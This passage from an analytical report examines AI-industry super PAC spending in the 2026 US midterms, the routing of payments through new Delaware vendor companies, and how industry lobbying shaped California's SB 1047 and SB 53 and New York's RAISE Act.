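In The Intercept's *How AIPAC and AI Spent Their Money This Midterm Election* (2026), Sledge found that the two networks spent $50.7 million on primaries but had spent only $8.5 million on the general election by late October. Just 5% of their direct spending had gone to contested general election races.

Campaign finance observers told Sledge that the industry pulled back because it had underestimated public anger about data centres and automation. That is plausible, but Fairshake's method would produce much the same pattern. In a safe district, the primary usually decides who goes to Congress, so that is where a donor can affect the outcome. A smaller gift in the autumn keeps the winner friendly. Sledge suggested on The Intercept's podcast that the goal might be "a few friends in Congress", since a few members can be enough to stop a bill.

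Leading the Future eventually spent about $10 million on the general election, mostly in safe seats. Some of its choices had little to do with its original purpose. Hashim and Irwin pointed out that it spent $200,000 supporting Representative Nathaniel Moran of Texas, a co-sponsor of the AI Kill Switch Act.

Victories in safe seats are no evidence that the spending moved voters, so the competitive races matter more. White, in *Election results*, counts a race as competitive if forecasters rate it a toss-up or only leaning toward one party. According to Gage, Leading the Future entered three competitive general election races and lost them all:

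- Senator Darline Graham, a South Carolina Republican, lost to the Democrat Annie Andrews. This was the network's largest general election bet.
- Aaron Flint, a Republican, lost in Montana's 1st District after American Mission spent $590,428 supporting him.
- Laurie Buckhout, a Republican, lost to Representative Don Davis in North Carolina's 1st District.

The North Carolina loss is debatable because *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways* (White, 2026) records Leading the Future's $509,000 for Buckhout as primary spending, and she won her primary. Gage also lists a victory outside the safe seats, by Democrat Jared Moskowitz in Florida's 25th District. A more generous count would therefore give the network one win and two losses, which is still a poor return.

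Alliance for a Better Future, a conservative group that favours the AI industry, did no better. It spent about $1 million on Mike Rogers in Michigan, $810,000 on Susan Collins in Maine and $171,000 on Ashley Hinson in Iowa, all Republican Senate candidates who lost.

### Separating the money from the wave

These defeats came in a very bad year for Republicans. Democrats flipped more than 40 House seats, according to Gage, and *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (Chow, 2026) reports that they won control of Congress. The table sorts the candidates Gage names by party and by the network that supported them.

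| Network | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|
| Leading the Future, outside safe seats | Moskowitz won | Graham, Flint and Buckhout lost |
| Public First | Manny Rutinel, Brian Poindexter, Bob Brooks and Wiener won | Pete Ricketts won; Carlos De La Cruz, Rhett Marques, Scott Singer and Alex Mealer lost |

Candidates' party predicted these results far better than the source of their AI money did. Across the two networks, all five Democrats won and seven of the eight Republicans lost. Public First wanted the same thing from candidates of both parties, yet all four of its Democrats won and four of its five Republicans lost. In the Florida race, the only one in the table where the networks took opposite sides, Leading the Future's Democrat beat Public First's Republican.

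Much larger spenders had the same experience. PaidForPolitics' *Scorecard* (2026) calculates the share of each group's general election spending that backed winners. The shares were 3% and 4% for SLF PAC and CLF, two of the biggest Republican groups, which together spent more than $560 million in called races. They were 100% and 91% for the Democratic groups WinSenate and HMP. President Trump's super PAC spent $471 million, but Republicans still suffered what Political Wire's *Trump's Super PAC Spent Nearly All Its Cash* (2026), quoting the New York Times, called "landslide Republican losses". A few million dollars from an AI network would probably not have saved a struggling Republican, whatever voters thought of AI.

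The Democratic wave also makes the record of the groups that attacked Republicans look better. Gage reports that all 11 targets of Guardrails Alliance and Tomorrow Together lost, but both groups targeted Senator Jon Husted of Ohio, so the count covers ten people. Nine were Republicans. The wave does not explain the defeat of the tenth, Representative Jimmy Gomez of California, a Democrat, but one race is too little evidence for a general conclusion.

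The best evidence that AI itself hurt a candidate comes from South Carolina. Andrews called her opponent "Data Center Darline", and on the same day voters elsewhere went against data centres in 40 of 41 local ballot measures. In an NBC exit poll, 56% of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote. In June, Rogelberg had reported a Blue Rose Research survey in which AI ranked only 29th out of 39 issues. The two polls asked different questions, however, and voters are more likely to call a subject important when asked about it directly.

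People oppose data centres because of water, noise and electricity bills, none of which the frontier safety laws regulate, so a vote against a data centre should not be counted as a vote for a law like SB 53. To measure the effect of the AI industry's spending, a researcher would have to compare the candidates it supported with candidates of the same party, in similar districts, who received none of the money.

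### Why the totals differ

Two trackers published different totals just after the election. White's tracker showed $79 million across 68 House and Senate seats, as Stan reported on 5 November. The publication Transformer's tracker showed $72.3 million on 6 November, according to Gage. Transformer's *About This Tracker* says it follows a selected list of committees with known ties to the AI industry. Gage's figure covers those committees' spending for or against candidates. The choice of committees and the timing of updates can change the total.

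The lower figure is probably incomplete. It includes $27.9 million from the industry's side, but Hashim and Irwin had already put Leading the Future's spending at $28.4 million in Transformer three weeks before the election, and the network spent more after that. Super PACs had to file their post-election reports by 3 December, and in early December Citation Needed counted $37.6 million across 50 races. Adding the $44.4 million that Transformer counted for the groups favouring regulation gives $82 million. This is only a rough check because the two trackers define their categories differently, but it suggests that $79 million is closer to the actual total.

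Supporters of regulation outspent the industry's network. The common view that industry money overwhelmed its critics is more accurate for the autumn of 2025, when Leading the Future had little organised opposition, than for the election as a whole.

Published figures for South Carolina differ for similar reasons:

| Amount spent supporting Graham | Source and coverage |
|---|---|
| $3.2 million | Transformer's tracker, as Gage cited it on 6 November |
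| $4.1 million | White on 4 November, covering the primary runoff and the general election |
| $4.8 million | Stan on 5 November, covering two super PACs linked to Leading the Future |
| $5.2 million | Citation Needed in early December, covering American Mission and Building the Future |

The last figure is the most recent and names both of the committees it covers, so it is the best one to use.

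Fundraising totals are much higher than any of these figures. In September, Campaign Legal Center, a campaign finance watchdog, found that AI companies, their executives and investors had given more than $180 million to super PACs and dark money groups. That sum includes gifts to both sides and money the groups saved or spent on things other than candidates.

### Payments through Delaware companies

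Federal law requires a super PAC to report whom it pays and for what. Think Big and American Mission have each reported paying most of their money to one company, and both companies are new. Sledge found that more than $30 million had passed through the two companies. Citing Sledge's article, Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026) reports that Think Big paid $21.3 million to Lantern Production Consultants and American Mission paid $17.4 million to Summit Ridge Media Group.

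Campaign Legal Center had complained to the Federal Election Commission about the arrangement on 5 May (*AI Industry-Funded Super PACs Unlawfully Evaded Transparency Rules, CLC Alleges*, 2026). By then, Think Big had reported paying 96.8% of its disbursements to Lantern, and American Mission had reported paying 94.4% to Summit Ridge, according to Campaign Legal Center's *Ending the Shell Game That Conceals Millions in Election Campaign Spending*. Lantern and Summit Ridge were registered on the same day, a few weeks before the super PACs began buying ads. Both companies gave mail centres as their official addresses, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Super PACs Are Improperly Hiding Payments, FEC Complaint Says* (2026).

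The complaint depends on whether the two companies are real suppliers. They supposedly provided everything from consulting to ad production, but neither has any visible business beyond its corporate paperwork. Campaign Legal Center infers that they passed the money on to established firms and argues that, if so, the super PACs were required to name those firms. It suggests that the firms may have wanted to avoid publicity for opposing AI regulation, or anger from politicians who expect consultants to work for only one party.

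That inference is reasonable but unproven. Leading the Future has defended its tactics as legal. The commission lacks the quorum to act on the complaint, so a ruling may be a long way off.

The arrangement conceals the network's vendors, but not its donors or how much each super PAC spent on each candidate. A full list of vendors might have let outsiders check Leading the Future's explanation of its link to the Acutus news site.

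### The donors step back

In February 2026, Leading the Future told the New York Times that it expected another $25 million from the Brockmans by the end of March, but the money never came. In June, Greg Brockman wrote to OpenAI's staff on Slack that he felt "terrible" about how the super PAC kept reflecting on the company and that he had no plans to give more. The Times published the message on 30 September (Stan, 2026, *Greg Brockman backs out of a second $25m donation*).

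Pressure from OpenAI's employees seems to have been the main reason Brockman withheld the money. They had criticised the first donation as an attempt by the company's leaders to block regulation. OpenAI had publicly distanced itself from the super PAC ten days before Brockman's message. In July, a group of employees said they would pool more than $200,000 for Guardrails Alliance. That is less than 1% of what Brockman withheld, but he also had to keep working with the employees who were angry. He had already said in a May interview that he did not agree with all of the super PAC's spending decisions.

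The investor Ron Conway also came to regret giving $500,000, according to his adviser Jay Carney. Leading the Future reported no new donations between July and September. In October Sam Altman said that AI money in politics was clearly not working. Altman had reason to distance OpenAI from an unpopular campaign, and he was speaking before anyone had voted in the general election. His criticism was still notable because OpenAI's president had helped to fund the strategy.

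The network can survive without the Brockmans and Conway as long as it keeps Andreessen and Horowitz, who supplied 62% of its disclosed money. It finished the elections with more than $20 million in the bank. After the results, it said it was "committed to a multi-cycle effort" and that 2028 would show who actually cared. Hashim and Irwin expect its next plan to be much more partisan. If they are right, the network will give up its bipartisan approach, the feature it copied most carefully from Fairshake.

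## Whether the opposition changed the laws

The industry's campaign money achieved little in the November 2026 elections, but legislators had already rewritten SB 1047, SB 53 and the RAISE Act, often in ways that companies had asked for. These changes don't by themselves prove that lobbying worked, because legislators also amend bills to fix mistakes their staff find, follow expert advice, or cut provisions to satisfy a governor. Lobbying is a more likely explanation if someone requested a specific change beforehand, the new wording closely matches the request, and the person who made the change has explained why.

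### The amendments to SB 1047

Wiener made his largest set of changes in August 2024, while the bill was in the Assembly Appropriations Committee. The table compares the earlier text with the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), the version sent to Newsom. The table leaves out the perjury clause, which Wiener removed at the same time.

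| Subject | Before August 2024 | Final text | Who had objected | Kind of objection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard developers must meet | "Reasonable assurance" | "Reasonable care" | Andreessen Horowitz; Mozilla and its co-signatories | Mostly a drafting fault |
| Regulator | A new Frontier Model Division | The existing Government Operations Agency, with a larger board | Anthropic | Policy |
| Civil penalties on developers | Possible before any harm | Mainly after harm or in imminent danger | Anthropic | Policy |
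| Fine-tuning | Compute threshold only | Compute threshold and a $10 million minimum | Andreessen Horowitz; Anthropic | Drafting fault |
| Shutdown switch | Could be read to include copies outside the developer's control | Only models the developer controls | Andreessen Horowitz; Li | Drafting fault |
| Safety tests | Specified before training | Recorded before release | Anthropic | Drafting fault |
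| Price lists | Developers and cloud providers had to publish uniform prices | No such duty | Startups and larger companies | Policy |
| Harm by other people | Link to the developer left partly to general law | Only harm the developer caused or materially enabled | Midha | Partly a misreading |

The change of standard was substantive. Reasonable care concerns only the developer's conduct, whereas reasonable assurance also depends on the result, so a developer that had taken every sensible precaution but still doubted its model was safe might have failed to provide it.

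The change in the last row responded to a fear that developers would be liable for anything a criminal did with their models. Nathan Calvin said in SafeSecureAI's overview that the sponsors never meant to override the ordinary rule that a developer is not responsible for a harm if its model made no difference to it.

Anthropic wanted the Frontier Model Division removed from the bill because a body with no experience of building frontier models would have set standards in a field that had no settled ones. Legislators removed it but gave its three main tasks to the Government Operations Agency: resetting the compute thresholds, issuing safety guidance and regulating auditors. They also enlarged the Board of Frontier Models, which was already in the bill alongside the Division, from five members to nine. Anthropic had also wanted the agency to be able to raise the compute threshold but not lower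 it, but the final text did not impose that limit.

Whether the state should be able to sue companies before any harm occurred was a real policy dispute. Anthropic (2024) wrote in its letter of 23 July that nobody yet knew which precautions worked, so the state might force companies to adopt the wrong ones. Supporters wanted the state to act in time to prevent a catastrophe.

Under the California Legislature's text of 5 June, the state could seek a civil penalty for a violation that had caused no harm, but a court could issue an injunction only after harm or when danger was imminent. The final text swapped these conditions, though Calvin expected California's general law to still make injunctions hard to obtain.

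In one respect, the final text limited enforcement more than Anthropic had asked. Anthropic's proposal would have let the state act against a developer that published no safety protocol or lied about it, even if nobody had been hurt. Under the final text, the Attorney General could have sought an injunction against that developer but not the penalty based on training costs.

The fine-tuning minimum is the best evidence that one company's request shaped the text. In July, Anthropic asked for a minimum of $10 million or 10 percent of the original model's cost, whichever was greater. Three weeks later, the bill included the $10 million minimum. Legislators left out the 10 percent test, which would have raised the minimum to $100 million for a model that cost $1 billion.

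Wiener also publicly linked his amendments to the industry's concerns. Platformer's *California's controversial AI bill is on the verge of becoming law* quotes him as saying that he had accepted "a number of very reasonable amendments" and believed he had addressed the core concerns of Anthropic and many others in the industry.

Anthropic got only some of the changes it wanted. In August, it described the amended bill as "halfway" between the original and its own proposal. The bill still required incident reports within 72 hours and identity checks on large buyers of computing power, and it gave broad protection to employees who reported dangers.

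Some objections also made the bill stricter. Legislators deleted the exemption for models without hazardous capabilities because the California Chamber of Commerce complained about it. The August amendments let the state impose binding rules on auditors and seek penalties from auditors who lied. They also required developers to publish safety protocols and audit reports that the earlier text had required them only to send to the state.

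These concessions won over few opponents. House Science Committee Democrats (2024) acknowledged the changes in a 19 August letter to the Assembly speaker, but still saw "substantial problems with the underlying construct of the bill". Of the large developers that had asked for changes, only Anthropic moved towards support.

### What Newsom took from the opponents

Newsom vetoed the amended bill anyway, giving two main reasons in his veto message (Newsom, 2024). He argued that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models, which could give the public "a false sense of security" because smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous. He also objected that it ignored whether people used a model in a high-risk setting, for critical decisions or with sensitive data.

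Newsom's second reason is the opponents' argument for regulating uses instead of models. His first only resembles an argument they made. Midha had criticised the compute threshold because he feared it would eventually cover smaller companies, whereas a law that followed from Newsom's criticism would have covered them from the start.

Newsom also shared the opponents' concern for innovation, and noted that California was home to 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies. But he disagreed with anyone who thought "there's no problem here to solve", which was roughly Midha's view. He also rejected OpenAI's main argument from the month before, that California had no part in regulating risks to national security. He wrote that a law for California alone "may well be warranted", especially if Congress did not act, and that the state could not wait for a major catastrophe.

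When Governor Gavin Newsom explained his veto of SB 1047, he did not mention prison, China, open-weight models or the cost of compliance for startups, which were the subjects of the best-known claims in the campaign against the bill. Those claims may still have made the bill easier to veto by making it controversial.

Newsom's stated reasons for vetoing SB 1047 do not explain very well why he signed SB 53 a year later. SB 53 concentrates on large companies even more than SB 1047 did, and its duties do not depend on whether people put a model to high-risk uses such as medical decisions.

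Newsom had also called for rules that could adapt, but SB 53's compute threshold is harder to change than SB 1047's would have been. If size thresholds and slow adaptation had been his decisive objections, he should have vetoed SB 53 as well.

The two bills differed most clearly in how much they demanded of developers. That suggests the burden on companies mattered more to Newsom than his message implied, though by 2025 he could also rely on an expert report he had commissioned. San Francisco Public Press' *California's New AI Safety Law Created the Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* counts 165 industry-side opponents who pressed for SB 1047's defeat. That number shows how much pressure he was under, but not whether he would have signed the bill without it.

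### From the veto to SB 53

Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar of the Carnegie Endowment and Jennifer Chayes of Berkeley led the working group that Newsom set up after the veto. Li had opposed SB 1047, as had Joseph Gonzalez, who co-wrote the group's report with her and others.

*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) still supported some regulation. It used the history of the tobacco industry to argue that companies should disclose their internal research on risk. It recommended requiring developers to report serious incidents and allowing users to report them voluntarily. It also recommended that legislators be able to replace compute with a different measure if compute stopped being a good guide to danger.

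Wiener based SB 53 on the report, and in July 2025 the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection added outside audits to carry out the report's advice on independent assessment. Legislators removed the audits and much else in September. The committee states that they narrowed the bill "to address opposition concerns". They also took contractors out of the whistleblower protections and replaced public disclosure of risk assessments for internally used models with confidential summaries to the state.

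The committee's explanation is strong evidence that opposition caused these cuts, but the committee did not say who asked for each one. The Public Press asked Wiener's office for the names, and a spokesperson replied that it was "unable to answer these questions". His staff confirmed that he had talked to TechNet before the vote and that Anthropic had provided "technical assistance". Gizmodo's *California Lawmakers Once Again Challenge Newsom’s Tech Ties with AI Bill*, citing Politico, says the tech industry was partly responsible for a reduction in the detail companies must report.

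The change to whistleblower protection is the easiest to trace. The working group had recommended protecting all employees and contractors, but the final law protects only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. Sunny Gandhi of Encode, which sponsored the bill, told the Public Press that AI companies had pressed Wiener's team about trade secrets and the harm from unfair disclosures. He said Encode also took these concerns seriously, so the companies' arguments may have mattered as much as their pressure.

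However, the Public Press overstates the law's limits when it describes these employees as unprotected until harm has occurred. SB 53 also protects an employee who reasonably believes that the company's activities pose "a specific and substantial danger" resulting from a catastrophic risk, even if no harm has occurred yet.

Wiener made a larger concession before the September negotiations, when he left liability for harm out of SB 53. MultiState's *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047* reports that he ended one social media post about the bill with the words "No liability". If he left it out because he expected it to provoke a veto, the opposition influenced the bill in a way that comparing its successive versions will not reveal.

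Transformer's *California's latest AI safety bill might stand a chance* notes that Leading the Future and a super PAC created by Meta both launched before the September amendments. That timing is weaker evidence of the opposition's influence than the committee's statement is. Legislators had many reasons to want a bill Newsom would sign, and he had vetoed the last one before either super PAC existed.

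SB 53 ended up close to what Anthropic had proposed in July 2024. It matches Anthropic's requests for a published safety protocol whose contents are left to the company, a 15-day deadline for reporting incidents, and enforcement that, before any harm occurs, mainly targets dishonesty and broken commitments. As Anthropic had also asked, it creates no new state regulator, requires no identity checks on buyers of computing power, and has no whistleblower rules for contractors.

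But the law lacks what Anthropic had called "the core of the proposal", a rule making a developer share liability if weaknesses in its protocol contributed to a catastrophe. If the law had simply followed Anthropic's wishes, it would have included that rule. The company's letter may have given Wiener a model, but other companies wanted even less regulation, and the working group had independently recommended transparency.

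### How Hochul rewrote the RAISE Act

In New York, the result matched the industry's request even more closely. According to the Public Press, OpenAI and Leading the Future lobbied Hochul to align the RAISE Act with SB 53. City & State's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs, but lawmakers still got some wins* (2025) reports that she then opened negotiations with a text copied almost word for word from the California law. She treated it as her best offer, and the talks stalled for a time. Her rewrite removed the ban on dangerous releases, cut the penalties and replaced the bill's spending test with California's revenue test.

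Hochul complained in her signing memorandum, quoted by Davis Wright Tremaine, that the bill would impose broad duties "without adequate specificity". The criticism fits the ban on release, because the text did not define when a risk became unreasonable. It does not explain the lower penalties or the revenue test, since the original figures of $10 million and $100 million were already specific.

Despite the industry's warnings about China, the revenue test also reaches fewer Chinese developers than the original spending test would have, because they tend to have lower revenue, according to City & State. The original bill, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), also covered some smaller models trained on a frontier model's outputs, a method called knowledge distillation. The amended act has no such clause, although such copying is one of American companies'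 and legislators' main complaints about Chinese developers.

The bill's sponsors, Gounardes and Bores, won some things back. Developers must report an incident within 72 hours of reasonably believing it has occurred. Hochul had first offered a 15-day deadline that applied only to confirmed incidents. Developers must also explain in "detail" how they will handle each risk. Gounardes considered the new oversight office another gain because it has broader authority than its California counterpart.

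The amendment also added duties. Developers must now publish a report with each new model and regularly summarize the risks from internal use, neither of which had an equivalent in the original, according to Cooley. The bill that legislators passed in June 2025 contained no audit requirement or whistleblower protections, so Hochul's changes that winter could not have removed them, although Cooley lists both as removed by the amendment.

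Industry pressure probably affected the outcome, given the known requests and the borrowed text. But Hochul had other reasons to copy California, since matching laws are cheaper to comply with and harder to attack as a patchwork. The sponsors also had reason to present the compromise as a victory. In the New York State Senate's *Landmark AI Safety Bill Signed Into Law* (2025), Gounardes's office announced that the act had passed "despite millions in lobbying by Big Tech firms". Bores said the negotiations had disproved the industry's claim that SB 53 was the most a state could ask for.

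### Two Illinois bills in 2026

Illinois enacted SB 315 despite TechNet's objections. The law requires the outside audits that California's legislators had dropped. Support from both OpenAI and Anthropic may have made it easier for Illinois legislators to overrule the trade group.

SB 3444, the proposed shield against lawsuits over catastrophes, divided the two companies and has not become law. The two outcomes fit the idea that the industry has the most influence when the large developers agree, but two bills in one state are weak evidence.

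### What research has found

*How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (Wei, Ezell and colleagues, 2024), the most direct study of these questions, is based on interviews with 17 AI policy experts about how companies influence American policy and what regulatory capture would look like. The experts worried most that capture would produce no regulation, weak regulation, or rules that served some goals at the expense of others.

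Fifteen of the 17 mentioned agenda-setting, which means influencing which problems and solutions policymakers consider. Thirteen mentioned advocacy, including lobbying. Ten mentioned influence over academic research, and nine mentioned control of the information that policymakers need. Seven described officials deferring to the industry because of its prestige, and seven described influence through the media.

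These figures show how many experts mentioned each channel and don't measure how well it works. Seventeen people cannot represent everyone involved in AI policy, and the study did not test their perceptions against successive drafts of a bill. The study is most useful for showing where to look for influence. If agenda-setting is as common as the experts believed, comparing amendments with letters will understate the industry's influence, because the most successful requests will have shaped the first draft.

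David Evan Harris, a former Meta researcher who has advised California legislators on AI bills, told a US Senate hearing in September 2024 that tech lobbyists arrive at the last minute asking to replace "shall" with "may". The Public Press cites this as a prediction of what happened to SB 53, but most of the law's central duties remained mandatory. Legislators instead weakened it by narrowing definitions, adding exemptions and removing whole requirements.

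The legislature's files probably contain better evidence on SB 53. When the Public Press requested records, the Senate Rules Committee released letters organisations had sent to other committees. It disclosed no direct communications with Wiener or his staff, citing an exemption that allows it to withhold them but does not require it to. Dated messages and draft amendments from the first week of September 2025 could show which company or trade group asked for each cut, and whether Wiener's staff had already decided to make it.
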